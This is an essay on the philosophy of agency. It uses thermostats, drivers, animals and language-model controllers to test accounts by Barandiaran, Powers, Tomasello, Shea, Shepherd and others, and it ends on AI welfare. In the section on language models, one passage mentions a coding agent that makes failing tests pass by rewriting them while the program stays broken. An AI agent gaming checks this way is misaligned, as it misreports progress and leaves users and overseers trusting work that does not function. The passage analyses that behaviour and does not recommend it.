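Barandiaran and Rama base norms on self-maintenance. On their account, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on its doing so, and the heart in turn depends on them. The same dependence determines how well each part is doing. Someone who has held their breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster because of the state of their body, and no outsider has to set that standard. If a house cools to 10 °C, the cold doesn't harm the thermostat, which has failed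 only by the standard of whoever set the dial.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so self-maintenance isn't enough to make a system an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson add two requirements, neither of which a flame meets. An autonomous system has to rebuild the structures that keep it going, as a cell rebuilds its membrane. An agent must also regulate how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.

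Human goals are harder for this view to explain, because many have nothing to do with staying alive and some are opposed to it. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, yet her goal harms the body whose upkeep was supposed to be the source of norms. Barandiaran and Rama reply that behaviour has a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a habit strengthens itself each time someone performs it. A single habit, such as a smoker's craving for the next cigarette, is more like a parasite than a subject. But a large web of habits that depend on one another forms an identity, which actions can help or harm as food or poison helps or harms a cell. The hunger striker may be preserving a way of life at her body's expense.

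This answer handles the example. But when self-maintenance meant keeping a body alive, a biologist could check whether something contributed to it. It is much harder to establish which habits make up someone's identity, and there is a risk of counting an action as self-maintaining just because the person chose it.

Machines can also come closer to self-maintenance than the usual contrast allows. Suppose a thermostat runs on a battery that fails below freezing. By keeping the house warm, it keeps itself working, so a freezing house would be bad for it in a modest sense. López-Díaz and Gershenson could reply that it still doesn't rebuild any of its parts. Its setting also doesn't match what it needs to keep working, since the battery only needs the room to stay above 0 °C and the dial is set to 20 °C. If the thermostat has any norm of its own, it is to avoid freezing, and the dial is set higher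 for the people in the house.

### Whether the origin of a goal matters

People did not choose most of their goals from scratch either. Evolution gave them hunger and thirst, and their parents and teachers gave them many of the rest. If a goal from outside can never be a system's own, people have hardly any goals of their own.

Knowing that a goal originated inside a system doesn't help much either in deciding whether the system is an agent. Imagine a thermostat that sets its target temperature at random when someone first plugs it in. Nobody chose its goal of 17 °C, but it is no more an agent than a thermostat set by a person.

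Barandiaran and Rama avoid the problem because their account concerns how a system is organised now. Evolution may have given people the need for a warm body, but the need is theirs because the body that produces the heat would fail without that heat. On this view, the objection to the thermostat should be that nothing in it depends on the goal being met, rather than that a user sets the goal.

Another possibility is that a goal becomes a system's own when the system can revise it. Children who learn to be tidy from their parents may decide at twenty that tidiness isn't worth the trouble. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a similar threshold, on which an agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment can always influence both its actions and its goals. An ordinary thermostat responds to its environment, but its setting stays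 the same whatever has happened to it. Some thermostats learn by recording when people turn the heating down and then lowering the set point at those hours. Their temperature goals respond to their history, but the revisions serve a further goal of matching what the occupants want, which the thermostats never revise. People may also have basic goals that they can't revise, so the difference between people and these thermostats could be how much they can revise.

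Where a system's goals came from still matters for other purposes. If an office thermostat is set to 31 °C, complaints should go to whoever set it. But even for these purposes, present arrangements can matter more than history. Ferreira distinguishes autonomous agents from delegated ones, which act on someone else's behalf. In this account, an agent is delegated if someone currently holds a mandate over it that they can revoke, regardless of where its goals came from.

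### Natural agents and language models

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want to make AI models more human-like could learn from how biological agents evolved. He cites research suggesting that the species on the line leading to humans had a series of agentive architectures that grew more complex and differed in kind. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. If these architectures differ in kind, improving a thermostat may never turn it into anything like a mouse, which counts against a single scale of agency.

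In a companion article, *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that nature can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, so it builds some organisms as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A thermostat pursues a goal and registers the results, but it can only switch a furnace on or off, so it has no decision to make about how to pursue that goal.

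A language model, a program trained to predict text, starts with language, which comes late in Tomasello's sequence. Whether there is also a feedback control system depends on what the model is connected to. When a model answers a question in one go, the user's request may serve as its goal, but the model gets no information about what its answer does in the world, such as whether a dish made from its recipe burnt. It can still correct its text as it writes, because each word it produces affects the next.

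Current systems often work differently. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model that receives a task as text, makes a plan, observes the results of its actions and uses them to plan again. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses language models as thermostats. In tests lasting about six hours, five models had to follow a target temperature that changed over time. Every 60 seconds, the model received the current, outside and target temperatures and returned a heater level, an on-or-off command for a fan and an explanation of its reasoning.

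In this arrangement, all four parts are easy to find:

- The represented goal is the set point in the model's input. It can affect the temperature through the heater or the fan, so it may even meet Ward's stricter criterion for representation.
- The status feedback is the temperature reading, which the model's earlier commands have affected.
- The corrective output is the next pair of commands. Changing only the reported temperature would confirm that it depends on the error. The model's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model could describe a correction that it does not make.
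- Gap reduction shows in the temperature record, as it does for any other thermostat.

The same check works for an agent that repairs software. The task description gives the goal, the test results give the feedback, and the agent's edits are the output. If fewer tests fail after each round because the program works better, the gap is shrinking. If the agent gets the tests to pass by rewriting them, the measured error falls to zero but the program is still broken, just as the nitroglycerin batch was still hot when the worker held the thermometer under the tap. In either case, the guided system is the whole loop of model, tools and connecting software, because the model alone has no access to results.

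Such a system can therefore be guided by a goal, but the thresholds for agency still lead to different answers. It is probably an agent by Orseau and colleagues' method, because "it is trying to fix the bug" is a far shorter description than a list of the model's billions of numbers. The forum post *tools agents and sycophantic things* treats "tool" and "agent" more loosely, as prototypes that help people predict a model's behaviour, with no need to decide once and for all which one the model is.

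The test of Kenton and colleagues is harder to apply. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it resembles the frozen policies that they generally exclude. But they count humans as agents partly because one can tell a human, in ordinary language, that an action now has a different effect, and one can tell a language model too. If it reads that the heater now cools the room, it can leave the heater off on a cold day without any change to its weights. The policy has adapted if "policy" means the way the model responds to a cold room, but not if it means the whole rule that leads from everything the model has read to what it does. The first reading seems fairer, since nobody would say that a person had failed to adapt just because they had always been disposed to respond to such news.

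On the self-maintenance view, a language model is not an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that it fails the conditions for autonomous agency, beginning with individuality, because it isn't a product of its own activity. They do think that people and models working together can produce new forms of agency. Connecting a model to tools gives it feedback about its task but does not answer their objection, because the model doesn't benefit from a repaired program, just as a thermostat doesn't benefit from a warm room.

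## What richer agents add to the four parts

A person driving to the station can change route, notice that a plan is failing, and give up the trip for something more important. A thermostat can do none of these things, whether or not it is already an agent. Each ability needs something that the four-part model doesn't mention, and an observer can test for each one separately.

### Loops that set goals for other loops

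A thermostat gets its set point from whoever turns the dial, but in William Powers's theory, living things set their own. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* treats this as his main departure from cybernetics. The theory's standard diagram, in *Perceptual Control Theory* by Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), shows the signal that specifies a loop's goal, or reference value, coming from higher control systems. According to *The Take Control Course*, many theories arrange the mind in levels, but only in Powers's is each level's output the reference value for the level below.

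Suppose a driver wants to catch a train. The driver's goals form a chain:

1. Destination: be at the station by nine.
2. Route: be on a road that leads there.
3. Lane: be in the middle of the lane.
4. Heading: point the car in a certain direction.
5. Wheel: hold the steering wheel at a certain angle.

Powers (2007) used lane position as an example of a variable that drivers control. The lane loop could set the goal for a heading loop, which could in turn set the goal for the angle of the steering wheel. In an illustrative case, a car is pointing straight ahead, half a metre to the left of the centre of its lane. If the lane loop sets 2° of heading per metre of error, the heading goal is 1° to the right, and the heading loop has an error of 1°. If the heading loop sets 5° of wheel per degree of error, the wheel goal is 5° to the right, and the driver's hands turn the wheel to that angle.

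As the car turns, the heading error shrinks and the wheel straightens. At a heading of 1° the car moves about 35 cm to the right each second. The lane error shrinks too, so the lane loop sets a smaller and smaller target heading. If we ignore the time the car takes to turn, its distance from the centre halves about every second.

Layers make the correction faster. If a gust swings the car 1° to the left, the heading loop has an error immediately, whereas the car takes a second to drift 35 cm. The higher loops also don't need to know how strong the driver's arms are. Powers and colleagues show that, when nothing disturbs a loop, the value it perceives settles at

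p = r × G / (1 + G),

where r is the goal and G is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself through the loop. If tiredness halves G from 60 to 30, the wheel reaches 97 per cent of the requested angle instead of 98 per cent.

One can test for layers by disturbing the system at one level and seeing which goals change. When roadworks close the road, the driver picks another road but still wants to reach the station. When a gust turns the car, the goal for the wheel changes but the goal for the lane doesn't. Two unconnected thermostats fail this test because nothing that happens to one changes the other's setting. Powers and colleagues describe an informal version for people, using the example of a man with his finger on a button beside a door. He is ringing the bell. Asking why he is doing this identifies a higher-level goal, perhaps visiting Aunt Mary, and asking how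 identifies a lower-level one, pressing the button.

There is better evidence for a hierarchy than for any particular list of levels. *The Take Control Course* cites reviews of brain imaging and computer modelling that support a hierarchy in the control of movement, and one review concludes that the higher elements are more stable or last longer. Powers eventually proposed eleven levels, but he arrived at them through introspection, according to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*. The psychologists Carver and Scheier also arrange goals in a hierarchy, and add that people's expectations of success influence whether they keep trying.

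Control can run from the bottom up as well as from the top down. In Tanida and Pöppel's model of driving, the levels cover the whole trip, the milestones along it, and manoeuvres such as overtaking. Higher and lower levels influence each other. An unpredictable event can interrupt the planned drive until the driver has reacted to it.

Layered control doesn't require a mind. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes a delivery robot that has to visit a list of places written by someone else. The robot can only steer left, right or straight, so its layers turn the list into steering commands.

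### Choosing by predicted results

So far the driver has only followed a route. To choose one, the driver has to predict how long each road will take before getting feedback from either. Suppose the motorway takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and an hour on the fifth, while the back road always takes 35 minutes. The motorway is faster on average, at 32 minutes. But if the driver's train leaves in 40 minutes, only the back road is certain to get the driver there in time. If it leaves in 30 minutes, only the motorway gives the driver a chance of catching it. Forward models also predict results, but they help to correct a movement that has already begun, whereas the driver uses these predictions to choose which action to begin.

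Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, treats this kind of choice as the second of four levels of agency. He starts from control systems such as thermostats and adds tiers that supervise the first. He uses living species to represent the extinct ones in which he thinks each level evolved.

| Level | What it adds | Where it evolved (living example) | When it emerges in children |
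|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Deciding whether to act | First vertebrates (lizards) | Early infancy |
| Intentional | Comparing possible actions | First mammals (squirrels) | 9 to 12 months |
| Rational, or metacognitive | Reviewing one's own decisions | First great apes (chimpanzees) | 3 to 4 years |
| Shared | Pursuing goals with others | Early humans | 9 to 12 months with a partner, 3 to 4 years with a group |

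A goal-directed agent makes "go/no-go" decisions, in which it only has to decide whether to do the next thing. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's summary of part of Tomasello's 2022 book, gives the example of a lizard that keeps checking its surroundings while it eats. When a snake approaches, the lizard stops eating, flares its frill and then runs. By contrast, a squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch has to choose between jumping and going back to take a longer way round. Tomasello thinks the squirrel imagines both before it moves.

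Much of Tomasello's evidence about children comes from tasks in which they must resist a tempting mistake. Eight-month-old infants can find a toy hidden under a single cloth. But if they have found it under cloth A and then watch someone put it under cloth B, they often look under A again. They don't reliably search under B until about 11 months. Until about the same age, infants who reach for a toy behind glass hit the glass instead of reaching around it. Tomasello infers that younger infants can decide whether to act but can't yet compare two actions.

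This inference is open to an objection Tomasello raises against other people's evidence. Six-month-olds tend to reach for a toy animal that has behaved nicely rather than one that has not. Tomasello says this may not be a choice between the two, since the infants may just go for the one that already attracts them. Likewise, 11-month-olds may look under cloth B because the latest hiding place now attracts them more than the earlier one. Detours can also be misleading evidence, as the spider *Portia* showed.

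A better test is to change the result of one option without letting the subject try it again, as in outcome devaluation with the young children and their video clips.

### Monitoring one's own decisions

A driver who has chosen the motorway may wonder whether that was a mistake. In Tomasello's model, this requires another tier, which supervises thinking and planning the way they supervise action. It lets an agent reconsider a decision in light of new information.

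Experimenters can test for part of this ability by letting animals decline difficult questions. Suppose a correct answer earns three grapes, a wrong answer earns none, and declining earns two. An animal gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above two thirds. If it can tell how sure it is, it should decline mainly on the trials it would have got wrong. But it might have learned that a certain kind of picture is usually difficult, and decline whenever it sees one. To rule this out, the experimenter can make some trials compulsory. With equally difficult pictures, an animal that monitors its own certainty should do better on the trials it chose to answer than on the compulsory ones.

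Great apes also seek information they lack. If a reward is in one of two containers, they look inside before choosing. This is good evidence that they can detect their own ignorance, but it doesn't show that they can reconsider something they already believe, which is closer to what Tomasello means by rational agency. Detecting a possible error can be simple. A thermostat with two sensors could sound an alarm if their readings differed, without reviewing any decision.

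### Sharing a goal

Two thermostats in the same hall can both be set to 20 °C without sharing a goal. If one thermostat's boiler breaks down, the other keeps its own boiler on longer, just as it would in colder weather. In what Tomasello calls shared agency, partners decide on a goal together and regulate each other's contributions, using norms about what each should do.

He contrasts chimpanzees with children. As emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* recounts, one chimpanzee starts to chase a monkey and others join in. If they kill it, they all grab what meat they can, and those who took no part in the hunt are treated the same as those who did. Children as young as three agree to work together when a task needs two people. The scramble for meat suggests that chimpanzees lack norms about sharing, though they might still have a common goal during the chase.

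Stopping one partner halfway through a task would be more informative. Someone with only a private goal should look for the easiest way to finish alone. Someone with a shared goal should try to bring the partner back, and might keep helping even after receiving their own reward. Persuading the partner to return is weak evidence of a shared goal by itself, because someone with a private goal might do the same if they needed the partner's help to finish.

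The additions need not come in a fixed order. Tomasello thinks rational agency evolved before shared agency, but on his timetable children share goals with a partner at least two years before they can review their own decisions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers not to rank systems on a single scale, and rates them separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chess program that controls only its moves could rate highly on planning and low on impact.

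### Conflict between goals

A system with several goals can work against itself. Suppose one room has a heater set to 22 °C and an equally powerful cooler set to 18 °C. It is 20 °C outside, so the room neither gains nor loses heat through the walls. Each device runs in proportion to its own error:

heater output = K × (22 − T)

cooler output = K × (T − 18),

where T is the room temperature and an output of 1 is full power. The room settles at 20 °C, where the two outputs are equal. If K is 0.1, both devices run at 20 per cent of full power. If K is 0.5, both run at full power, and the room is still at 20 °C.

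Each device has its own goal, feedback and correction, and keeps the room closer to its setting than the room would otherwise be. So both fit the four-part model, but neither reaches its goal, and making them respond more strongly only wastes more energy. If they were simple on-off devices, both would run at full power between 18 and 22 °C. Their effects would cancel, so within that range the room's temperature would drift with the weather as if neither device were there.

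*Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (New Savanna, 2013) quotes a 1973 passage in which Powers described conflict in the same way. When two systems control the same quantity at different values, one can correct its error only by increasing the other's. He thought that the better the systems were at controlling, the more violent the conflict would be, and that it could disable parts of the brain's organisation "as effectively as if they had been cut out with a knife". He considered conflict the brain's most serious malfunction short of physical damage. The room makes it easy to understand the claim that better control leads to more violent conflict, but the claim about the brain's most serious malfunction is about people and would need clinical evidence.

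In people, the conflict often begins several levels above the actions. *The Take Control Course* describes someone whose goal of being successful leads to a goal of meeting deadlines, and then to staying late at work. In *Experiences of a transdiagnostic group, the Take Control Course*, the goal of being a good friend leads to keeping in regular contact. A person with both goals may have to choose on a Thursday evening between finishing a project and meeting a friend. They need to compare the two higher goals or find a way to serve both, such as meeting on Friday, because leaving work faster won't resolve the conflict.

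Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency often overlook the need for unity of purpose. He distinguishes outcome-directedness, which depends only on a system's behaviour, from goal-directedness, which depends on real representations inside it. Attributing goals on the basis of behaviour, as Dennett does, already assumes some coherence, because attributing goals to a system that keeps undoing its own work won't predict what it does.

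A realist, who looks for representations inside the system, has no such guarantee. Sprevak and Fallon explain in *Intro to the Symposium* that realists tend to attribute representations one at a time, treating whether a system contains one as largely independent of whether it contains another. An engineer who opened a box containing both the heater's controls and the cooler's would find one setting of 22 °C and another of 18 °C. Each might be a good representation of a goal, but nothing about either would require the two to be compatible. Shea concludes that a realist account of agency must also mention the mechanisms that keep a system's goals and actions coherent.

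One such mechanism gives each goal a weight. Suppose a single controller chooses the temperature that minimises

w × (22 − T)² + (T − 18)²,

where w is the importance of the higher setting relative to the lower one. If w is 1, the best compromise is 20 °C, and if w is 3, it is 21 °C. Either is workable, but the weight has to stay fairly stable. If w alternated between 3 and one third every few hours, the controller would heat the room to 21 °C, cool it to 19 °C, and start again. Its decision would be the best one available by its current weights, yet each decision would undo the last.

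In *Representation and Agency*, Shea illustrates this kind of instability with someone at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. The person should not put food first one moment and status first the next, because each action would undermine the other. One can test for coherence by offering the same trade-off repeatedly. A driver who pays a £3 toll to save ten minutes in the morning but refuses to pay £1 for the same saving in the afternoon needs some relevant reason for the change, such as being in less of a hurry.

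People would often fail such a test, and Shea accepts that much incoherence is normal in human action. He therefore treats the sophistication of coherence mechanisms as one dimension of agency, rather than as something a system either has or lacks. An ordinary thermostat has only one goal, so it is never incoherent. Coherence mechanisms become more important as a system acquires more goals and more ways to pursue them.

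### Control across circumstances

Adding these abilities should make an agent succeed more often and in more varied conditions. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) measures an agent's control with respect to a goal by how often it achieves that goal across a well-selected set of circumstances. In each one, a plan for achieving the goal must help cause the agent's behaviour.

A single success does not show that an agent has control. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a poor baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, exactly as he intended. If the ball had come in slightly higher or faster, he would almost certainly have missed. Bill, who plays darts, hits the bullseye 11 times in 100 throws, so his control over hitting it is 0.11. He lands within an inch of the bullseye 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.46 or 0.82 by those looser standards,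 and each figure measures something different about his throwing.

The measured degree of control also depends on which circumstances we include. An amateur darts player might do well in a familiar pub and badly everywhere else, while a professional does well in any pub and with most darts. Shepherd says the set of circumstances must be large enough that adding more makes little difference, and that we must specify which conditions vary. Even then, he doesn't think any one set is always right. Someone's control may be 0.8 in one set and 0.26 in another, and averaging the two could hide the reason for the difference.

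This measure can apply where guidance cannot. Feedback doesn't guide a dart in flight, but Bill still has some control over where it lands. Feedback alone also could not distinguish an ordinary accurate shot from the stampede that Davidson's gunman set off, but this measure can. Over many similar shots, a good marksman would often hit the target, but wild pigs would hardly ever kill the victim after a miss.

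However, a high success rate is not enough to show that a system uses feedback. The heater on a timer would succeed every time if the test cases included no change in the weather. Shepherd also says that systems and their parts can have control without being agents. For control to be an agent's, the plan has to belong to the agent rather than to a subsystem such as early vision, and he relies on an intuitive understanding of that distinction.

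### Robust agency and moral status

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently rich agent would matter morally for its own sake, which is what they mean by calling it a moral patient. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, consider this possibility for AI systems. They note that "agent" can be broad enough to include thermostats, and that some people might think even this basic agency sufficient for moral status. They set that view aside and ask about "robust" agency, which requires particular kinds of mental states and processes. They distinguish three levels:

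- An intentional agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, which represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do.
- A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A rational agent can also judge whether they are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

These levels don't match Tomasello's, although some of the names are the same. A chimpanzee that reconsiders a decision is a rational agent in his scheme but might be only a reflective agent in this one.

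Each level offers a different reason for moral concern. If someone has desires, their life plausibly goes better when those desires are satisfied, perhaps even if they never find out. That would explain how burning a dead novelist's last manuscript could harm her. Reflecting on a desire and endorsing it makes it more fully one's own. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and in the Kantian tradition they are owed respect because they are rational.

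A common reply is that satisfying a desire matters only if the one who has it is conscious. The novelist example doesn't settle this, because she was conscious when she wanted her book to survive. Someone can accept that burning the manuscript harms her and still deny that anything can harm a being that has never felt anything. A stronger version is that moral status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Long and colleagues point out that some contemporary Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard, now base moral status on sentience instead of rationality.

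It is also unclear whether robust agency is possible without consciousness. If a desire is just a state that represents how things ought to be and helps to produce behaviour, an unconscious system could have one. But some philosophers think that a real desire has to involve conscious feeling. If they are right, any robust agent would be conscious, and its agency would not be a separate route to moral status. Long and colleagues leave these questions open and argue only that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is sufficient for moral status and that some AI systems will soon be robust agents.

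The four parts alone imply neither consciousness nor moral status. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C has an error of five degrees, but nothing in the model makes that error unpleasant or bad for the thermostat. On some theories, however, agency can be evidence of consciousness. One list of indicators that Long and colleagues discuss includes "minimal agency", which requires a system to learn from feedback and select its outputs in pursuit of goals, especially when goals compete. An ordinary thermostat does not learn and has no competing goals, so it lacks this indicator.
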